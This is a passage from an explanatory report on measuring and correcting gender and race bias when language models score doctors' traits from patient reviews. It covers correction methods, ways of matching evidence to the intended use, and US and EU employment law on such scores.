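| Correlation with star ratings | The scores follow patients' satisfaction | Prejudice among patients; whether the traits are distinct |
| Overlap between traits, compared with the overlap in human grades | The model separates the traits as well as people do | Whether people separate them correctly |
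| Comparison with surveys of randomly chosen patients, by group | The scores reflect the views of patients who don't post | Prejudice among all patients; the doctor's actual conduct |

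## Correcting the scores and deciding where to use them

If a doctor's name or pronouns affect a model's scores, software can replace "Dr. Susan Hale" and "she" with "the doctor" before the model reads the reviews. The software would have to tell the doctor apart from nurses and relatives, which is hard in a sentence like "she was rude but he fixed my knee". If it made a mistake, the model could score the doctor on someone else's behavior.

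Edited reviews still contain wording that reviewers use mostly about women. To measure how much the edited reviews reveal, researchers can have a second model predict each doctor's gender from them. About two-thirds of the scored doctors are men, so always predicting "man" would be right about 67% of the time, and a model that does much better must be using clues in the text. Even perfect editing would not change the text gap.

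### Changing how the model grades

The gendered sample remarks in the physician prompt are easy to fix, for example by changing "She diagnosed me quickly" to "The doctor diagnosed me quickly". But any change to a prompt can shift everyone's scores, so the researchers would have to grade all the physicians again and repeat the validation.

Rewording the prompt until the gap between men and women disappears would be a mistake, because the final prompt may have closed the gap by chance. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then checked whether the labels led to the same statistical conclusions as human labels. Prompt wording explained very little of the overall risk of a wrong conclusion. But by choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts, a researcher could find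 a "significant" effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and hide 98.1% of the real effects. Developers can guard against this by choosing the prompt on one set of human-graded profiles and testing it on another.

The prompt should also reserve "Low" for doctors whom patients criticize, and require "No Evidence" when nobody mentions the trait. Silence would then no longer lower the scores of doctors with few reviews, but more doctors would have no score. In the physician study, 17% already lack a score for agreeableness and 43% lack one for emotional stability. Physicians with an agreeableness score average 0.61. If the others could have any score from 0 to 1, the average for all physicians could be from 0.51 to 0.68. That range is much wider than the gap between men and women on this trait, where men score only about 0.01 higher. The extremes are unlikely, but anyone who publishes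 a gap this small should also publish the shares of men and of women without a score.

Scoring each review separately and averaging the results would give every review a known weight. It would also keep one patient's dialect from affecting how the model scores another patient's review, and the spread of the scores would show how uncertain a doctor's average is. However, the model would have to score about 18 times as many documents, many of them too short to support a score.

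Scoring reviews one at a time could also increase the effect of names. Suppose, as in the earlier formula, that the model's starting estimate is 0.04 higher for men than for women, and that this estimate carries as much weight as five reviews. If twenty reviews are scored together, the starting estimate adds 0.04 × 5/25 = 0.008 to the gap. If they are scored one at a time, it adds 0.04 × 5/6 = 0.033 to the gap in each score, and averaging the twenty scores doesn't reduce it. Anyone who scores reviews singly should therefore remove the names first. No published study seems to compare the two approaches by gender or race.

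### Adjusting scores by group

None of these changes corrects for prejudice among patients. A hospital could offset that prejudice by adding points to women's scores. Supporters of this adjustment can fairly argue that leaving the scores alone isn't neutral, because the unadjusted scores still reflect the prejudice.

The trouble is knowing how many points to add. Men lead by roughly 0.062 on perceived clinical competence, and adding 0.062 to every woman's score assumes that the whole gap is bias. Luo and colleagues report averages of 0.844 for surgeons and 0.665 for primary care doctors on this trait. If men and women were spread across these two fields as they are in the Healthgrades sample, the difference in specialty alone would put men ahead by

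(0.298 − 0.071) × (0.844 − 0.665) ≈ 0.041.

That is about two-thirds of the gap. The calculation is rough because it leaves out every other specialty, but if it is anywhere near right, adding 0.062 to women's scores would place them well ahead of equally good men in the same field. A fixed bonus also helps a woman whose patients judged her fairly as much as one whose patients didn't.

Employers in the United States also face a legal obstacle. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred them from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It is unclear whether a trait score drawn from reviews counts as such a test, but a hospital that added points for women before deciding on promotions would run a considerable legal risk.

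Comparing doctors only with others in their specialty is safer, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's gender. Luo and colleagues recommend this adjustment for context, with emergency medicine and psychiatry in mind. But it also removes any real difference in care between specialties from the scores.

### Correcting averages with human labels

A researcher who only wants to know the average gap between men and women doesn't need to repair every doctor's score. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, describe a method called design-based supervised learning, which combines model scores for everyone with human scores for a random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

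corrected average = average model score in the whole group + average of (human score − model score) in the sample.

Take the earlier example in which the model averages 0.70 for men and 0.65 for women. Human readers grade a random sample of each. They agree with the model about the men on average, and they score the women 0.03 higher than the model does. The corrected averages are

men: 0.70 + 0.00 = 0.70

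women: 0.65 + 0.03 = 0.68

and the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The correction has removed the extraction bias and left the text gap. If patients described women less favorably than they deserved, the remaining 0.02 still contains that prejudice, along with any that the human readers share.

The full method allows researchers to sample some documents more heavily than others. Each document gets the value

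g<sub>i</sub> + (L<sub>i</sub> / π<sub>i</sub>) × (R<sub>i</sub> − g<sub>i</sub>),

where g<sub>i</sub> is a prediction of the human score from the model's score and other known facts, R<sub>i</sub> is the human score, and π<sub>i</sub> is the document's chance of selection for human grading. L<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a human graded the document and 0 otherwise, so ungraded documents simply keep their predictions. If researchers grade 100 of 10,000 documents at random, π is 0.01 and each human correction counts a hundred times, on behalf of the documents nobody graded. To avoid overfitting, the researchers train the predictor on one part of the human-graded sample and apply it to another.

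However biased the model is, the corrected average will be right in large samples as long as researchers know every document's chance of being selected for grading and no chance is zero. This is no longer guaranteed if they grade whichever documents are convenient.

In one test by Egami and colleagues, a language model labeled 500 texts for misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. Estimates of the share of misinformation from the model's labels alone were off by 9.0 percentage points, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. With 100 human labels, Egami and colleagues' method removed the bias, and the intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so the model's labels helped a little.

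The same would be true of the physician scores. If human scores for competence have a standard deviation of 0.35, the gender gap estimated from the 300 graded profiles alone would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.084. Adding the model's scores for everyone else would narrow it to about ±0.063. The largest gap in the study is about 0.062, so even it would fall just short of statistical significance if the correction left it unchanged.

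Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off on a larger scale. Across 2,361 hypotheses, uncorrected labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from small models about half the time. Correction methods, including this one, brought false positives down to the intended rate but increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. This mainly reflects the limited data rather than a fault in the methods, because a few hundred human labels often can't settle whether a small gap exists, and the uncorrected analysis hides that uncertainty.

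Since human grading is expensive, it may help to collect more of it where the model does worst. Mehrotra and colleagues start with a small random sample, train a second model to predict the language model's errors from demographic information, and then choose further labels in proportion to the predicted error. Their tests grouped the people rating the texts, not the people described in them. On offensive comments, the method collected an average of 25.8 labels from raters aged 50 and over, compared with 21.6 under uniform sampling. The error for that group fell from 5.64 to 5.24 percentage points, but the average error across the three age groups rose from 3.86 to 6.04. On politeness ratings, the error for the oldest group fell further, from 13.63 to 11.23, while the average error rose slightly.

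For trait scores, researchers could direct more human grading to doctors with many second-language reviews in the same way. This makes more sense if the aim is to protect the group that the model scores least accurately than if the aim is one accurate national figure. Either way, the method corrects group averages but can't determine whether Dr. Hale's own score is too low.

### Matching the evidence to the use

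How much evidence a trait score needs depends on what happens when it is wrong.

| Use | What an error costs | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Describing national patterns | A false belief about a group of doctors | Human grades for a random sample, to correct the averages; comparisons within specialties |
| Private feedback to a doctor | Wasted effort or needless worry | Quotations that support each grade; enough reviews to outweigh chance |
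| Public ranking or patient matching | Lost patients for the doctor, a worse choice for the patient | Narrow limits on extraction bias in each group and specialty; agreement with surveys of randomly chosen patients |
| Pay or promotion | Lost income, or a stalled career | All of the above, and independent evidence that the score tracks conduct equally well in every group |

National description is the easiest to justify, because individual errors matter less in a large average and researchers can correct the rest.

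Feedback is also fairly safe if the doctor sees the patients' remarks as well as the grade. A doctor who reads "he never looked up from the screen" can judge whether it is true. The grade itself adds little because it is imprecise. If single reviews of the same doctor vary with a standard deviation of 0.40, as in the earlier example, an average of ten reviews has a margin of error of about ±0.25. That is one whole grade, so a drop from "Moderate to High" to "Moderate" may be due to chance.

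In a public ranking, two doctors whose scores differ by only 0.01 can land several places apart. Chatbots could add to the effect by favoring doctors near the top of a list. In the audit by Gillani and Baig, the models chose the doctor in fifth place 6.2 percentage points less often than the doctor in first place, even though the order was random. If a site listed doctors by trait score and a chatbot read the list, a doctor ranked too low because of a small error could lose both patients who read the list themselves and patients who asked the chatbot.

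Luo and colleagues suggest matching patients with doctors whose personalities complement theirs, but they offer no evidence that patients matched this way do better. A randomized trial could test this, and it should also check whether matching sends patients to female doctors for warmth and to male doctors for expertise.

The physician scores are far from adequate for decisions on pay or promotion, not least because nobody has compared them with what the doctors actually did.

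### Retesting when the model changes

A validation result applies only to the model, prompt and settings that were tested. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may change cloud models without notice and withdraw old versions. A doctor's score could then fall from 0.75 to 0.50 from one year to the next because the supplier updated its software, so a hospital should at least record the exact version and prompt behind every score.

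Some of the retesting needs no human readers. Before switching models, the hospital can have the old and new models grade the same reviews, then calculate the average change in score for men and for women. If women's scores fall by 0.02 and men's don't change, the switch has widened the gap by 0.02. This comparison can cover every doctor, so the estimate will be precise, but it doesn't show which model is right. For that, the hospital needs a fixed set of human-graded profiles, which it should keep private so that they don't end up in a model's training data.

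Gillani and Baig built their audit for repeated use. They fixed the sets of doctors before the main data collection, so anyone can run the same test on a new model and compare the results. A trait-scoring system could use a similar fixed set of name and pronoun swaps. The set of human-graded profiles needs new entries from time to time, because patients' language changes and new doctors join. The hospital should also decide in advance how large an extraction bias would make it stop using the scores, because after a year of relying on them it will be tempted to accept any result.

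### What the law requires

The law is strictest where employers use the scores. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to inform decisions on promotion or dismissal, or to evaluate workers' performance and behavior. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but never those that profile people, and scoring someone's personality is clearly profiling. A European hospital that used trait scores to evaluate its doctors would therefore come under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. A review site that showed the same scores only to patients would probably not count as high-risk.

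Developers often have no data on race, which makes subgroup validation difficult. European law gives such data special protection and restricts its use. Article 10 of the Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Data on gender and age doesn't have this special protection, so ordinary data protection rules apply.

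The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for employment systems until as late as December 2027, so a hospital would need to check which date applies.

In the United States, whether employers can legally use trait scores depends largely on disparate impact, a disputed doctrine under which an employment practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Under the traditional test, a worker must show that a specific practice causes a large statistical disparity. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. Even if it does, the worker can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. A trait score that held back women's promotions could fail this test.

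In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and require an employer to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose, according to Knappenberger's Courthouse News report, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). Under that standard, a hospital could defend trait scores much more easily. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion mischaracterizes how the doctrine works, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and workers can still sue.

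Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems.

A company that sold trait scores to hospitals might also have to follow the rules for credit reports and background checks. Federal law's definition of a consumer report covers information on someone's character or general reputation if an agency supplies it for employment purposes. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a lawsuit, Kistler v. Eightfold AI, that tests whether these rules apply to AI scores of job applicants. If they do, doctors could gain the right to see and dispute their scores.

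### New York's audits and the four-fifths ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify the candidates. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. The law would probably apply to a New York hospital that relied on trait scores for promotions, but not to one that used them only for private feedback.

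For tools that produce scores, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the overall median. They then divide each group's share by that of the highest-scoring group to get an impact ratio. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so auditors often borrow one from federal guidelines of 1978, which treat a ratio below 0.80, or four-fifths, as evidence of adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the federal employment commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the 1978 ones.

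The same scores can pass the four-fifths rule at a low cutoff and fail it at a high one. Suppose a hospital's scores follow a bell curve, two-thirds of its doctors are men, and men score higher by a Cohen's d of 0.177, the largest gap in the physician study. About 52% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median, a ratio of 0.87, which passes. If the hospital promotes the top tenth, it picks about 11.0% of the men and 8.0% of the women, a ratio of 0.73, which fails.

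The ratio also depends on whether one counts the doctors who succeed or those who don't. If a hospital sends 2% of men and 4% of women for retraining, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 2. Among doctors not sent, the rates are 98% for men and 96% for women, so the ratio is 0.98. The ratio also can't show whether a disparity comes from extraction bias, a text gap, or a real difference in conduct.

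Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) reports one such audit. The company's tool interviews job applicants and helps assess their answers, so it scores people on their own words, not on reviews. Eightfold ran the tests and an outside firm, BABL AI, audited them. Among real applicants, 75.4% of men and 74.7% of women scored at or above the median, a ratio of 0.99. Normally only about half would, so many applicants must have tied at the median. These ties make the measure coarse, because it counts an applicant at the median the same as the top scorer.

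Eightfold didn't know the gender of 1,235 applicants, or 43% of the total, and left them out. Its age figures cover the same number of applicants and imply that about 69% of those 1,235 reached the median. Even if all 1,235 were women, the ratio would be about 0.94, so the omission probably didn't change the verdict.

The figures for race are much weaker evidence. Eightfold had too little real data, so it had a language model play applicants with 12 different personas and gave them names typical of each group. The lowest ratio among the seven racial groups was 0.963. This test is close to a name swap, so it shows that the tool hardly reacts to names but not how it scores real applicants of different races, who may speak differently from one another and from a language model. Rao and colleagues found a wide gap between Indian and British interview transcripts after removing the names, and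 an audit with invented applicants could have missed it.
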